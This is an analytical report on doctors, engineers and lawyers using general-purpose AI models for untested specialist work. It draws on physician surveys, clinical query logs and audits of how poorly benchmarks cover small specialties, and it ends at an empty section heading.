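# General-purpose AI models in small safety-critical specialties: off-label use, missing evaluations and who pays for assurance

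## What off-label use of a general model means

Doctors, engineers and lawyers in small specialties use AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for work the models may never have been tested on. In the winter of 2023–24, a Swedish physician told researchers, "I have used ChatGPT on occasion to get help with rare conditions". The physician wanted suggestions for possible diagnoses. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) quotes this and other remarks from a survey of 357 physicians.

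*Off-Label Medication* gives the European Commission's definition of a rare disease as one that affects no more than 5 people in 10,000. A family doctor with 2,000 patients would expect at most one of them to have any particular rare disease. Many of these diseases are far rarer than that, and a doctor may see one only once in a career. That doctor has good reason to want help but is poorly equipped to notice a wrong answer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, very probably did not know how often ChatGPT was right about the disease either.

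Off-label use of a general-purpose model means using it for a specialist task that the developer has neither tested it for nor offered it for. The phrase comes from medicine, where doctors often prescribe drugs for diseases that the regulator did not consider when it approved the drugs.

### The terms

A general-purpose model is an AI model built for many tasks rather than for one profession. *Using generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Scott, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) calls such models task-agnostic and notes that, with a suitable prompt, they may perform tasks that are new to them. Older medical AI programs each did one job, such as looking for bleeding on head scans, so their makers could test that job before selling them. ChatGPT's developer can't test every use in advance because nobody can list all the tasks users will give it.

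A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and researchers use to compare models. HealthBench, one of the benchmarks OpenAI (2026) cites for its healthcare products, consists of realistic medical scenarios. Physicians wrote the marking schemes used to score a model's answers. The score is evidence of how well the model handles those scenarios and, with less confidence, similar ones.

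Assurance is documented evidence that a system is good enough for a stated use, with someone answerable for it. British structural engineers have a form of this for their own designs. Once an engineer issues a piece of work for review, a chartered engineer must check it and accept responsibility for its correctness, according to the Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models*. A benchmark score can be part of the evidence for a system, but it doesn't make anyone answerable for it.

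Work is safety-critical if an error in it can kill people, harm their health or take away their liberty. The patient-safety organisation ECRI gives an example in *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*. It asked a chatbot whether surgical staff could place a return electrode, the pad that carries current out of the body during electrosurgery, over a patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot said they could, but following that advice would have put the patient at risk of burns.

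A low-volume specialty is a field with so few practitioners or cases that a dedicated tool or test would earn back little of its cost. Nuclear criticality safety, the work of preventing accidental chain reactions in fissile material, employs few people worldwide. A rare disease has few patients, even if there are enough doctors. A field can also be small in published text. Chemical plants employ many process engineers, but their companies keep most hazard studies private, so there is little text for a model to learn from or for an outsider to build a test with. A field may be small in only one of these ways. Having few practitioners makes it hard to find people to write and mark a test, while having few cases makes it hard to count errors.

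### Off-label prescribing of medicines

Before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, the company must show that it is safe and effective for its intended uses. The approved label sets out the diseases, the dose and the known risks. Once a drug is approved, doctors may generally prescribe it for an unapproved use when they judge it medically appropriate, for instance because no approved drug exists for the patient's disease, according to the FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*. *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (Bodie, 2021), a report for the US Congress, gives estimates that 12% to 38% of prescriptions in doctors' offices are off-label. It cites a 2006 study in which Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford found strong scientific support for only 27% of off-label prescriptions by office-based physicians. The picture looks better in cancer medicine,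 where a 2018 study of 43 drugs classed 91% of the off-label uses in a national reference list as well accepted.

Small groups of patients depend most on off-label treatment. *Off-label prescribing of targeted anticancer therapy at a large pediatric cancer center* cites European studies in which up to 90% of newborns in intensive care received it. Doctors also treat rare diseases mostly off-label, because trials in such small populations are so expensive.

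### How far the analogy holds

The Swedish physician turned to ChatGPT for much the same reason that a paediatrician gives a child an adult drug. Each has a patient to help and nothing available that was made for the case. In the pilot survey that *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* describes, some health professionals thought that keeping AI to its designed purpose might stifle innovation, and one pointed to doctors who prescribe diabetes drugs for weight loss. Others wanted to keep to the designed purpose, since that use is the most likely to have been evaluated.

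Both camps assumed that the AI has a designed purpose. Narrow medical AI does, though its makers often state it badly. *How AI should be used in radiology* found incomplete or ambiguous statements of intended use for a significant number of commercial products. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* cites a review in which only 4 of 213 regulated radiology devices had clear labelling for use in children. A radiologist who uses a tool intended for adults on a child's scan is working off-label in nearly the medical sense.

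A general-purpose model has no approved specialist use to depart from. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, are mainly a list of prohibitions. The list doesn't include any specialist tasks that OpenAI vouches for. OpenAI forbids automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as medicine, law and critical infrastructure, and adds that its rules don't replace professional duties.

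BLOOM, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), came with something closer to a label. *Stronger Together* (2023) reproduces the model's documentation, in which the developers put high-stakes settings out of scope, along with biomedical, legal and financial uses. They described the intended uses only as types of task, such as answering questions and summarising, whereas a drug label names the conditions the drug is approved to treat. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) likened exclusions of this kind to the cautions around off-label medicines, and found that about 53% of the discussion of out-of-scope uses concerned critical tasks or systems.

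Medicine now has a partial exception. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes a version of ChatGPT for verified doctors, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States. OpenAI offers it for evidence review, documentation and reasoning through possible diagnoses, and leaves clinicians responsible for every decision. An American doctor who asks it about pneumonia is not working off-label. If the same doctor asks about a disease with forty known patients, that use is also on offer but may well be untested. OpenAI says physicians have reviewed its models' outputs across 30 areas of focus, but there are thousands of rare diseases. The Swedish physician could not have signed up, because OpenAI admitted only US clinicians at launch.

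Unlike medicines, models also change from one year to the next. OpenAI built its January 2026 healthcare products on GPT-5.2. By September it had released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares with an intermediate model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A hospital pharmacist who had checked the January model on fifty questions about a rare metabolic disease would have had to repeat the check. The results would probably have been better, but the pharmacist could not have known that beforehand. Even within one version, rewording the prompt may change the output, as *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* warns.

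A doctor who prescribes a drug off-label still knows from trials how it affected people who took the approved dose. Bodie points out that proper dosing and side effects in the new use remain unknown, but the trials give the prescriber a starting point, and for some drugs reference works also grade the evidence for off-label uses. A general-purpose model may never have been tested on anything close to the task. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that tests before release are an unreliable regulatory tool for these models, because prompts, later adjustments and the surrounding organisation all affect performance. That objection applies to large fields too, but they can make up some of the loss by studying models in use. OpenAI cites a study with Penda Health, a primary care provider, in which an assistant built on its models reduced errors in diagnosis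 and treatment. A clinic that sees three patients a year with a given disease cannot run such a study.

A model has one advantage over a drug, because a professional can read its answer and reject it, whereas a drug acts on the body once the patient has swallowed it. How much protection this gives depends on the reader. An engineer who asks for a formula can look it up in the design code, as the Institution of Structural Engineers advises. A doctor who has never seen the disease can check whether a cited article exists, but has less basis for judging whether the suggested diagnosis fits the patient.

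The term "off-label" fits the motive for such use and the lack of evidence behind it, but it is misleading if readers infer that the model has other specialist uses that were tested in trials and approved.

### Untested, unauthorised and unlawful

Discussions of this practice often fail to distinguish between a model that nobody has tested for the task, one that the employer has not approved, and one that the law forbids for the purpose. ECRI, for example, describes chatbots in a single sentence as neither regulated as medical devices nor validated for healthcare. The two often coincide, but a model's regulatory status is a legal matter, separate from whether there is evidence that it works.

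The term shadow AI adds to the confusion. It usually means AI tools that staff use at work without their organisation's approval. Petersson and colleagues classed their physicians' tools as shadow AI because no employer had procured or endorsed them and they had not gone through conformity assessment, the check that European law requires before anyone may sell or use a regulated product such as a medical device. Neither fact shows how accurate ChatGPT is on rare conditions, because an employer can approve a tool that nobody has tested and staff can use an excellent tool without approval.

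| Condition | Who settles it | A case in which only this condition holds |
|---|---|---|
| Untested for the task | Whoever runs a suitable test | An engineer, with the firm's permission, asks about an old type of floor on which nobody has tested the model |
| Unauthorised by the employer | The employer | An American pharmacist puts a common clinical question to ChatGPT for Clinicians in a hospital that has not approved it |
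| Unlawful for the purpose | Legislators, regulators and courts | A hospital approves a well-tested diagnostic tool that lacks the conformity assessment the law requires |

The engineer's case matters most for small specialties because nothing about it looks irregular. The Institution of Structural Engineers allows its members to use language models for help with calculations and reports. It recommends giving the model the country, the type of structure and, for a historic building, its age. It tells engineers to ask for the method with clause numbers and to do the arithmetic themselves. It strongly discourages using a model as an independent checker, and it holds the person who used the model responsible for the work. Suppose an engineer follows all of this while assessing an iron-and-concrete floor from the 1890s, and neither the firm nor the law forbids using the model. If nobody has tested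 the model on floors of that kind, the engineer still does not know how often it gets them wrong. The Institution's warnings do not supply that error rate, since they concern language models in general, and the answer it quotes on how well they calculate came from GPT-4 in June 2025.

It is not clear whether the Swedish physician broke the law. Petersson and colleagues hold that clinical use of ChatGPT lacks a legal basis without conformity assessment. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* focuses on the intended purpose, meaning the use the maker states for the product, and concludes that a general tool does not automatically become a medical device when someone else uses it medically. It still advises against using an uncertified tool to reach a specific diagnosis. The physician's use was untested and unauthorised on either reading.

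### What models can do in late 2026

None of this means the models are weak. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on a large set of tasks that people had also done, and rated each task's difficulty by how long it took them. METR, the nonprofit that ran the tests, had earlier found that the length of task leading models could complete doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the November 2026 update added tasks that would take people far longer, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. In medicine, The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported that the model behind ChatGPT for Clinicians outscored doctors who had unlimited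 time and web access. OpenAI built that benchmark and ran the test itself, but its models also lead in outside evaluations such as Stanford's MedHELM.

A model that does one kind of work well may do another badly. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America also reported. A specialist in a small field may have a task that models do well, one they do badly, or one that mixes both kinds of work.

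A model can have a high average score without anyone knowing how it performs in that specialist's field. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. Counting one response per conversation, that leaves about 28 failures. If one conversation in a thousand concerned a rare disease, the test included about seven of them. The model could have failed all seven and still scored 99.6%.

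## Surveys and usage data on specialists who use general models

Most American doctors now use some form of AI at work. Surveys are less clear about how many use a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT, and they show almost nothing about how often doctors use one for a rare disease. The results also depend heavily on what the researchers counted as use.

### How many doctors use AI at work

The American Medical Association (AMA), a US doctors' organisation, surveyed 1,692 physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reported that 81% used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. The full report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, defines the 81% more loosely, as physicians "reporting any awareness or use".

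The AMA showed physicians a list of 17 uses of AI and asked which they had incorporated into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% picked at least one. The AMA reached 81% by adding the 9% who didn't know which uses their practice offered, an answer that wasn't available in 2023. Counting only physicians who picked a use, the share rose from 38% in 2023 to 48% in 2024 and 72% in 2026. The AMA cautions against strict comparison because it changed the questionnaire between surveys.

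In the AMA's 2026 survey, 39% of physicians used AI to summarise medical research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024, and 17% used it for help with diagnosis, up from 12%. Many of the other uses were clerical, such as drafting visit notes or replies to patients. The AMA didn't ask which products physicians used, so a doctor whose hospital has bought software that writes up consultations counts as a user, as does one who asks ChatGPT about a rare cancer.

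Commercial surveys of US physicians report similar totals. Doximity (2026), a professional network that also offers AI tools, surveyed 3,151 physicians in 15 specialties. TechTarget reported that AI use among them rose from 47% in April 2025 to 63% in January 2026, with neurologists reporting the highest rate. EMARKETER's *Frequency of AI Use in Clinical Practice Among US Physicians* (2026) warns that the respondents may not represent physicians in general. In a survey of 836 physicians by Inizio, which helps drug makers bring products to market, 82% regularly used at least one AI platform, but only 19% had high confidence in the accuracy of AI (PMLiVE, *AI in the clinic*). Vaidya's *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (2026) also reports that many physicians use AI in clinical decisions despite doubts about its accuracy.

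Surveys that cover more countries have more mixed results. *Physicians need more support to use AI* describes a survey of 1,049 physicians in 50 countries and territories, conducted between June and September 2024. Many of them had never used an AI tool in healthcare.

Only one of these research teams asked solely about named general-purpose models. In February 2024, Kharko, Locher and colleagues asked 1,006 British general practitioners (GPs) whether they had used ChatGPT, Google's Bard or Microsoft's Bing AI in any part of their clinical work, and 205 (20%) said they had (*Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, 2025). This is the clearest measure of general-model use among doctors, but it is nearly three years old and comes from a convenience sample. The team recruited through a website for doctors, where 19% of the GPs who received an email completed the survey, compared with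 only about 4% of those who just saw a notice on their home page.

### ChatGPT compared with specialised medical tools

The main specialised rival to ChatGPT in American medicine is OpenEvidence, a chatbot marketed to medical professionals and free for verified users. It searches a collection of medical literature, including journals its maker has agreements with, and writes its answers from what it finds. Its maker offers it for clinical questions, so doctors who use it for them are not using it off-label.

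Two surveys, seven months apart, had opposite results on whether doctors use general models or specialist medical tools more. For *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues (2026) emailed a survey in August 2025 to all 70 hospitalists (clinicians who look after patients on the wards) at a large American teaching hospital. The hospital had not endorsed any AI tool, but 36 of the 54 who replied used one in clinical work. Of those 36, 28 chose OpenEvidence, a medical tool, and 4 chose ChatGPT, which the researchers took as a sign that clinicians prefer medical tools.

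Another survey, in March 2026, covered 1,165 physicians in the United States, Britain, Canada, China, Germany, France and Italy. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians' AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* reported that 92% used generative AI in their clinical practice and that ChatGPT came first by a wide margin. A third survey, from 2025, also put general tools ahead. FOX 13 News' *Americans using AI to diagnose health issues, study finds* reported that 48% of the clinicians surveyed, who were from several countries, used an AI tool for work.

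| Survey | Respondents | Tools each could name | General-purpose tools | Specialised tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagla and colleagues, August–September 2025 | 54 clinicians at one US hospital | One | ChatGPT 7%, Gemini 2%, Copilot 2% | OpenEvidence 52%, ClinicalKey AI 4% |
| EMARKETER, March 2026 | 1,165 physicians in seven countries | Several | ChatGPT 83%, Gemini 50% | OpenEvidence 36%, UpToDate 32% |
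| FOX 13 News, 2025 | Clinicians in several countries | Several | 97% | 76% |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the questionnaires. Bagla and colleagues let each hospitalist name only one platform, so someone who used OpenEvidence every day and ChatGPT every week would count only as an OpenEvidence user. The number who used ChatGPT at all could therefore be anywhere from 4 to 36, or 7% to 67% of respondents. In the March 2026 survey, the shares for the four tools add up to 201%, so physicians must have been able to name more than one.

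Even 67% is below 83%, and the choice of countries probably explains part of the gap. OpenEvidence markets itself only in the United States, while six of the seven countries in the March survey are elsewhere, so a doctor in Germany or China, for example, has had less reason to hear of it. Timing may also have contributed, since OpenAI released its healthcare products in January 2026, between the two surveys. EMARKETER notes that the 83% could include versions of ChatGPT made for clinicians, so some of that use may not be off-label.

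Chance is a poor explanation. If the 54 hospitalists were a random sample, 4 out of 54 would be consistent with a true share of roughly 3% to 18%. But they were colleagues in one department, who may well adopt the same tool on each other's recommendation, so the result is weak evidence about American hospitals in general.

The 2025 figures suggest that many clinicians use both kinds of tool. If 97% of the clinicians who used AI used a general tool and 76% used a medical one, at least 73% must have used both. FOX 13 News, however, wrote that most were turning to general tools and not to medical ones. The same survey found that only 16% of clinicians used AI to help make clinical decisions, so much of this use must have been for something else. Use also varied between countries, from 71% of clinicians in China to 36% in the United States, which is another reason not to compare an international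 total with an American one.

Companies that sell specialised tools give an account closer to the hospitalists'. Wolters Kluwer, which sells the healthcare-specific tool UpToDate, says in *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* that clinicians tend to rely on such tools while patients use general ones. OpenEvidence (2026) advertised a study from Stanford and Harvard in which physicians chose its product more often than all other chatbots combined. Both claims could be true of doctors' first choices even if doctors also use ChatGPT a great deal.

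### Questions outside the doctor's own field

Query logs avoid some of these problems because they record what clinicians asked, without relying on their memory or candour. A team led by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital analysed OpenEvidence's logs in a study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. The logs covered about 271 million questions from 952,008 American clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026, an average of about 285 each. The number of clinicians using the platform each month rose from 355 to 703,265 over that period.

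The researchers used a language model to sort the questions by purpose and topic. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, especially treatment. Diagnosis made up only 13.9%. Anupam Jena, one of the researchers, said that physicians often use AI "in areas where they don't have specific expertise". Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that the share of questions outside the clinician's own field ranged from 35% to 88% by specialty and was highest in emergency medicine.

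The 88% probably overstates how far these doctors were from their own expertise. Emergency physicians routinely treat heart attacks, asthma and broken bones, but a question about any of them could count as belonging to another specialty. The low end of the range is harder to discount, because even in the specialty with the smallest share, about a third of the questions were outside that specialty.

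Younger doctors are also overrepresented among users. Physicians within ten years of graduation used OpenEvidence more than any other group, relative to their share of the workforce. Bagla and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of age among their hospitalists, although 16 of the 20 aged 35 or under used AI, compared with 20 of the 34 older ones. With so few people, a real difference of that size could easily fail a significance test.

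The logs come from a single specialised product, so they can't show what doctors ask ChatGPT. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence. The journal's publisher also has an interest, because the JAMA Network licenses content to the platform, as *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article written for Swiss doctors, points out. These interests are a reason to treat the study's description of the users with some care, but its basic finding, that clinicians ask a great many questions outside their own specialty, is not especially flattering to the company.

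### Why doctors turn to ChatGPT

The best evidence on motives in rare cases comes from a survey of Swedish physicians by Petersson and colleagues. They asked open questions such as "How has AI changed the way you perform your work tasks?" and had not set out to study ChatGPT. While sorting the written answers, they noticed that physicians were describing tools that no hospital had bought or approved, so they restarted the analysis with those tools in mind. Because nobody had asked about unapproved tools, the physicians who mentioned them had little reason to exaggerate, but the survey missed any who used ChatGPT and chose not to mention it.

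The study describes motives but does not measure prevalence. A polling company recruited the physicians from an online panel and paid each about $148 for completing the questionnaire. Of 557 eligible physicians, 357 completed it. A screening question admitted only those who already used AI in their work, so the sample cannot show what percentage of Swedish doctors use it. The team warns that doctors with an interest in technology were more likely to respond, and it did not try to count how many used ChatGPT. The answers date from December 2023 and January 2024, when the models were far weaker than those of late 2026.

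Several physicians used ChatGPT to think through cases, as they would with a colleague. One entered a patient's history, examination findings and test results, with identifying details removed, and received a list of possible diagnoses. Others consulted it when they were unsure of a diagnosis. One physician asked it about symptoms that were hard to interpret, and wrote in English because ChatGPT worked better in English than in Swedish. Testing the model in English would have shown little about how well it worked for a colleague who wrote in Swedish.

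The physicians also used the tools in many other ways. One turned complex radiology reports into letters that patients could understand. Others caught up on research or tried the tools out of curiosity, and several programmed their own. They asked for more help with rare and complicated diagnoses, and with choosing a treatment when many variables matter at once.

Petersson and colleagues conclude that doctors use unapproved AI mainly to make up for the lack of approved tools, and that a ban alone is unlikely to stop them. The lack of approved tools explains the rare cases well but curiosity less well, and it does not explain why a doctor who already has a specialised tool would still open ChatGPT.

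Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 German trainee general practitioners between March and June 2026 for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*. The trainees most often used ChatGPT and the AI features of Amboss, a medical reference service. Some trusted Amboss more because they knew where its information came from. Others found ChatGPT faster and more helpful, and one trainee, who thought highly of Amboss itself, considered its AI far less mature than ChatGPT. They mostly used free applications on their own devices. If these trainees are typical, a specialised tool for every small field would reduce the use of general models but not end it.

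The trainees also described using AI because they had nobody to ask, a motive only hinted at in the Swedish answers. Nine of the 17 used AI to check a judgment they had already formed. One explained that a GP in an outpatient practice is alone with the patient, whereas "in the hospital you just call the senior physician." Seven thought that working alone made AI more useful to a GP but also made it more tempting to accept an answer uncritically. Most had encountered false information or invented references, and one trainee said that noticing an error requires "a certain amount of knowledge."

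In the British survey by Kharko and colleagues, rural GPs were less likely to have used one of the chatbots than GPs in the largest cities. In villages and hamlets, 11 of 115 GPs had used one (about 10%), compared with 43 of 172 in the largest cities (25%). The survey is from early 2024, when users were mostly early adopters, and rural doctors may have caught up since. Still, doctors with a strong reason to want help, such as those who work in isolation, will not necessarily be among the first to use a chatbot.

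Of the 18 hospitalists who did not use AI, 14 preferred other resources, such as the PubMed database of medical papers. Seven doubted AI's accuracy, and seven mentioned that the hospital had not endorsed it or made it available. In the AMA's survey, 71% of physicians were concerned about patient privacy when using tools their institution had not provided, compared with 42% for tools it had. For adoption, 88% considered it important that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and efficacy and keep monitoring it. Since 72% had already brought AI into their practices, many presumably use at least some tools without that validation.

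### Engineers and lawyers

These percentages do not apply to engineers or lawyers, who have different specialised products and employers, but surveys of those professions can be misread in the same ways. A survey that asked structural engineers only whether they use AI would not separate drafting, such as having ChatGPT tidy up an email, from work on which lives depend, such as asking it how to assess the strength of an old floor. A total that included writing computer code would be even harder to interpret, because the code could run a firm's website or calculate the load on a beam.

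The hospitalist survey is the more useful warning for lawyers. If a law firm pays for a legal research product, its lawyers may well name that product when a survey lets them name only one, even if they also use others. A lawyer who practises alone may have no such product and no senior colleague to ask. The German trainees were in a similar position, but the findings on British village doctors are a reason to measure sole practitioners' use of ChatGPT before assuming that they rely on it more than lawyers at large firms do.

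### Small specialties in large surveys

Surveys of the whole profession are too small to show how doctors in a small specialty use AI. The March 2026 survey covered 15 specialties in seven countries. An even split would give 78 physicians per specialty, or about 11 per specialty in each country. EMARKETER reported at least 85% use in every specialty, but the sample included only those 15. The AMA sorted its respondents into eight broad groups, one of them "Other or Not Specified". If a specialty accounts for one doctor in a thousand, the AMA's 1,342 answers on AI use would include one or two doctors from that specialty, and they would be counted in a larger group.

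The wording of the questions also makes the surveys likely to miss AI use for rare cases. A doctor who asks ChatGPT about an unfamiliar disease twice a year might reasonably tell the AMA that AI is not part of her practice. Most of the AI users in the hospitalist survey said they used it for each type of task no more than a quarter of the time. Specialists in a field with few cases would be expected to use AI infrequently, and infrequent use is the kind that people are most likely to leave out.

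Some specialists will also keep quiet about using general models. The hospitalist survey was anonymous, but the hospitalists had to log in to answer it, and the team reminded them in person. Someone who used a tool the hospital hadn't endorsed might have ticked "no". The Swedish team found unapproved use only because physicians volunteered the information. Surveys of this kind probably understate such use, but they can't show by how much.

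Query logs are large enough to provide better data on rare diseases. If only one question in a million were about a given disease, the OpenEvidence logs would still contain about 271 questions about it. The company could list the rare diseases its users ask about most, which would show where tests are most needed. A developer of a general-purpose model could attempt the same, but would have more trouble telling doctors' questions from patients'.

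Usage logs and surveys cannot show whether patients are better or worse off. In the March 2026 survey, 12% of physicians said that AI significantly influenced their clinical decisions, and another 61% said it did to some degree. In Inizio's survey, 36% said it had influenced their choice of treatment pathway. Such influence may correct a doctor's mistake or introduce a new one. Jena said in October 2026 that there was still little information on how AI affects patients. The study of 271 million questions did not measure whether the answers were right.

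## Which specialties AI benchmarks cover

A specialist who wants to know how often a model is right can look for a benchmark in the field. Research teams that compared existing benchmarks with lists of occupations found many tests of programming but few of law, engineering or management. Benchmarks probably cover small specialties less well than the published figures suggest, because those figures are for very broad groups of jobs.

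### How a coverage audit works

A coverage audit starts with a list of occupations. For each benchmark task, the auditors decide which occupations do that kind of work and mark them on the list. Coverage is the share of occupations with at least one mark.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) audits 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over several steps, for instance in a web browser. It uses O\*NET, a US government database that sorts 1,016 occupations into 23 job families and lists typical tasks for each. For example, accountants are in the business and financial operations family, and one of their tasks is preparing adjusting journal entries.

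The 43 benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks, many of them much alike. The team drew small batches from the larger benchmarks until new batches stopped adding much coverage, which left 10,288 tasks. GPT-5 then read each of these tasks alongside the list and picked out every entry it matched. The team defined coverage as

coverage = |φ(E)| / |P(T)|

where E is the set of benchmark tasks, φ(E) is the set of distinct entries they match, and P(T) is the set of all entries on the list T. An entry counts once, whether it has one matching task or ten thousand. All 43 benchmarks together covered 56.5% of the list.

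Wang and colleagues also counted the examples in each job family, which is a better guide to where the effort goes. Computer and mathematical jobs, which make up 7.6% of US employment, received by far the most. Legal work received 0.3% of the examples, architecture and engineering 0.7%, and management 1.4%. The team estimates that 70% of legal work, 71% of architecture and engineering, and 88% of management is digital, so physical work doesn't explain these low shares.

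The percentages are shares of 19,179 examples, so law has about 60 and architecture and engineering about 130. The total exceeds the 10,288 sampled tasks, probably because a task that matched two families was counted in both. Human checkers agreed with about nine in ten of GPT-5's matches. That is accurate enough to show that programming dominates, but the legal figure is unreliable. If GPT-5 had wrongly classified one example in 330 as law, those mistakes would account for the entire legal total.

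The audit left out ordinary question-and-answer tests, so a low share for law doesn't mean that nobody has tested models on legal questions. Wang and colleagues point out in an appendix that such tests already cover many of the neglected fields well. Those fields lack tests of a whole piece of work, such as reading a file, finding the relevant documents and producing a draft.

### What the 56.5% counts

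The 56.5% is almost certainly a share of job families rather than occupations, since 13 out of 23 is 56.5%. Wang and colleagues also give a coverage figure for each of the 43 benchmarks, and every one is a multiple of 1/23, allowing for rounding.

Neither the paper nor its appendix states whether the team counted job families or individual occupations. The formula would work for either, but the results fit job families better. The team credited nine tasks from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, with covering 21.7% of the list. That equals five job families, which nine varied projects could easily cover. If the team had counted occupations, it would equal about 161 of the 743 that involve computer use, or about 18 per task.

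Counting by job family doesn't show whether a benchmark covers a small specialty. Nuclear criticality specialists and bridge designers both belong to architecture and engineering, so a single task about an office floor plan would count as covering both. The 0.3% for law avoids this problem because it is a share of examples, but it doesn't show which areas of law the 60 or so examples came from.

Counting occupations would be more informative, but it would still miss many of the fields where off-label use matters most. The US occupational classification has one entry for lawyers, whether they handle house sales or extraditions. A rare disease isn't an occupation, so a list of jobs can't show whether a benchmark includes it. To find those gaps, an auditor would have to start from a list of diseases or areas of legal practice.

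### A map of 55 fields

*Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark that Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) released in June, maps specialties in more detail. They used a language model to screen O\*NET's occupations for work whose main products can be made at a computer, which left 117 occupation codes. They grouped these into 51 subdomains and added four newer fields that the official classification lacks.

Sun and colleagues then placed 16 major earlier benchmarks on this map of 55 subdomains. Together, the 16 missed 13 subdomains. The benchmark's developers said in a talk that earlier tests did not cover manufacturing at all (Snorkel AI, *Agents’ Last Exam*, 2026, transcript). Snorkel AI hosted the talk and worked on the benchmark. Of the earlier benchmarks that Sun and colleagues list individually, MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, covered the most subdomains, 26. But each of its questions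 takes seconds to answer, and on the map, an exam question counts as much as a project that takes a professional several days.

Five benchmarks appear in both audits, with quite different results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Share of 23 job families (Wang and colleagues) | Share of 55 subdomains (Sun and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Projects written by professionals | 48% | 29% |
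| WebArena | Tasks on a handful of websites | 39% | 7% |
| OSWorld | Use of desktop software | 30% | 9% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 22% | 25% |
| SWE-bench | Repairs to open-source software | 13% | 9% |

WebArena reaches more than a third of the job families but only 4 of the 55 subdomains. Its tasks take place on six websites, so the lower figure seems closer to what a professional would mean by coverage. A coverage percentage means little without the list of fields and the rule for counting a match, and the two studies differ in both. Wang and colleagues let a single task match several families, whereas Sun and colleagues used the categories each benchmark's makers had published. The Remote Labor Index is the exception because Wang and colleagues had only nine of its tasks.

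*Agents' Last Exam* has at least one task in every subdomain, including the 13 that were gaps. Professionals contributed projects they had already completed, and engineers turned these into tasks that a program can score. The collection has 1,490 tasks, or about 27 per subdomain, but the team keeps about nine-tenths of them private so that developers can't train models on them. The published results are based on about 150 tasks, fewer than three per subdomain.

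One of the public tasks gives an agent nine chest X-rays. Two readers have each marked where they think part of the lung has collapsed, and the agent must choose the better mark. An agent running Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.33 out of 1. It looked closely at only a few of the images and used rules of thumb and the marks' coordinates to decide the rest. A later model may well score perfectly, but that wouldn't show how well it reads a child's X-ray or recognises a rare lung disease.

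### Questions from professional rulebooks

*ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) covers more occupations at lower cost by using language models to write multiple-choice questions from rules that regulators, licensing boards and professional societies publish for practitioners. Each correct answer had to follow from a quoted passage. One question asks what a vet should do about the concentration of anaesthetic gas in the air while operating on a large animal. The US workplace safety agency's guideline is no more than 2 parts per million over an hour, but GPT-5.4 chose an answer with a wrong limit.

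ORQA has 480 questions on 116 occupations, including butchers, sheet-metal workers and other manual trades that agent benchmarks mostly leave out. It is less suited to small specialties. Krishnan and colleagues looked for occupations within each group in order of total pay (the number of workers multiplied by the average wage), so occupations with few workers were considered later. They also needed public documents, and a method that draws on published rules can't capture what process engineers know about hazards if their companies keep the hazard studies private.

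Without web access, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 62.4%, and GPT-5.4 scored 60.3%. With a search tool, the leading models reached 78–80%. The team removed every question that three smaller models could all answer, so these scores don't show how often the models would be wrong on ordinary professional questions. Some questions test whether a model has seen a particular document more than whether it understands the job. For example, one for flight attendants is about boarding pay under a single airline's union agreement.

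Krishnan and colleagues report results by occupation, which is what a specialist would want. GPT-5.4 got every question right for financial managers and every question wrong for actuaries, sheet-metal workers, and fish and game wardens. Each occupation has only three or four questions, so these zeros could be due to chance, although the team describes them as specific blind spots. If GPT-5.4 had a 40% chance of getting any question wrong, whatever the occupation, it would get all three wrong 6% of the time and all four wrong 3% of the time. Across 116 occupations, chance alone would produce between three and seven zeros. GPT-5.4 had three among the occupations with at least three questions.

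Other leading models also scored at or near zero on the same occupations. This confirms the result less than it seems to, because they answered the same few questions, and every model can get a question about an obscure figure wrong. ORQA describes its results for thinly covered occupations as exploratory. It shows that specialist questions can be produced cheaply, but it doesn't yet establish that GPT-5.4 is bad at actuarial work.

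### What the laboratories publish

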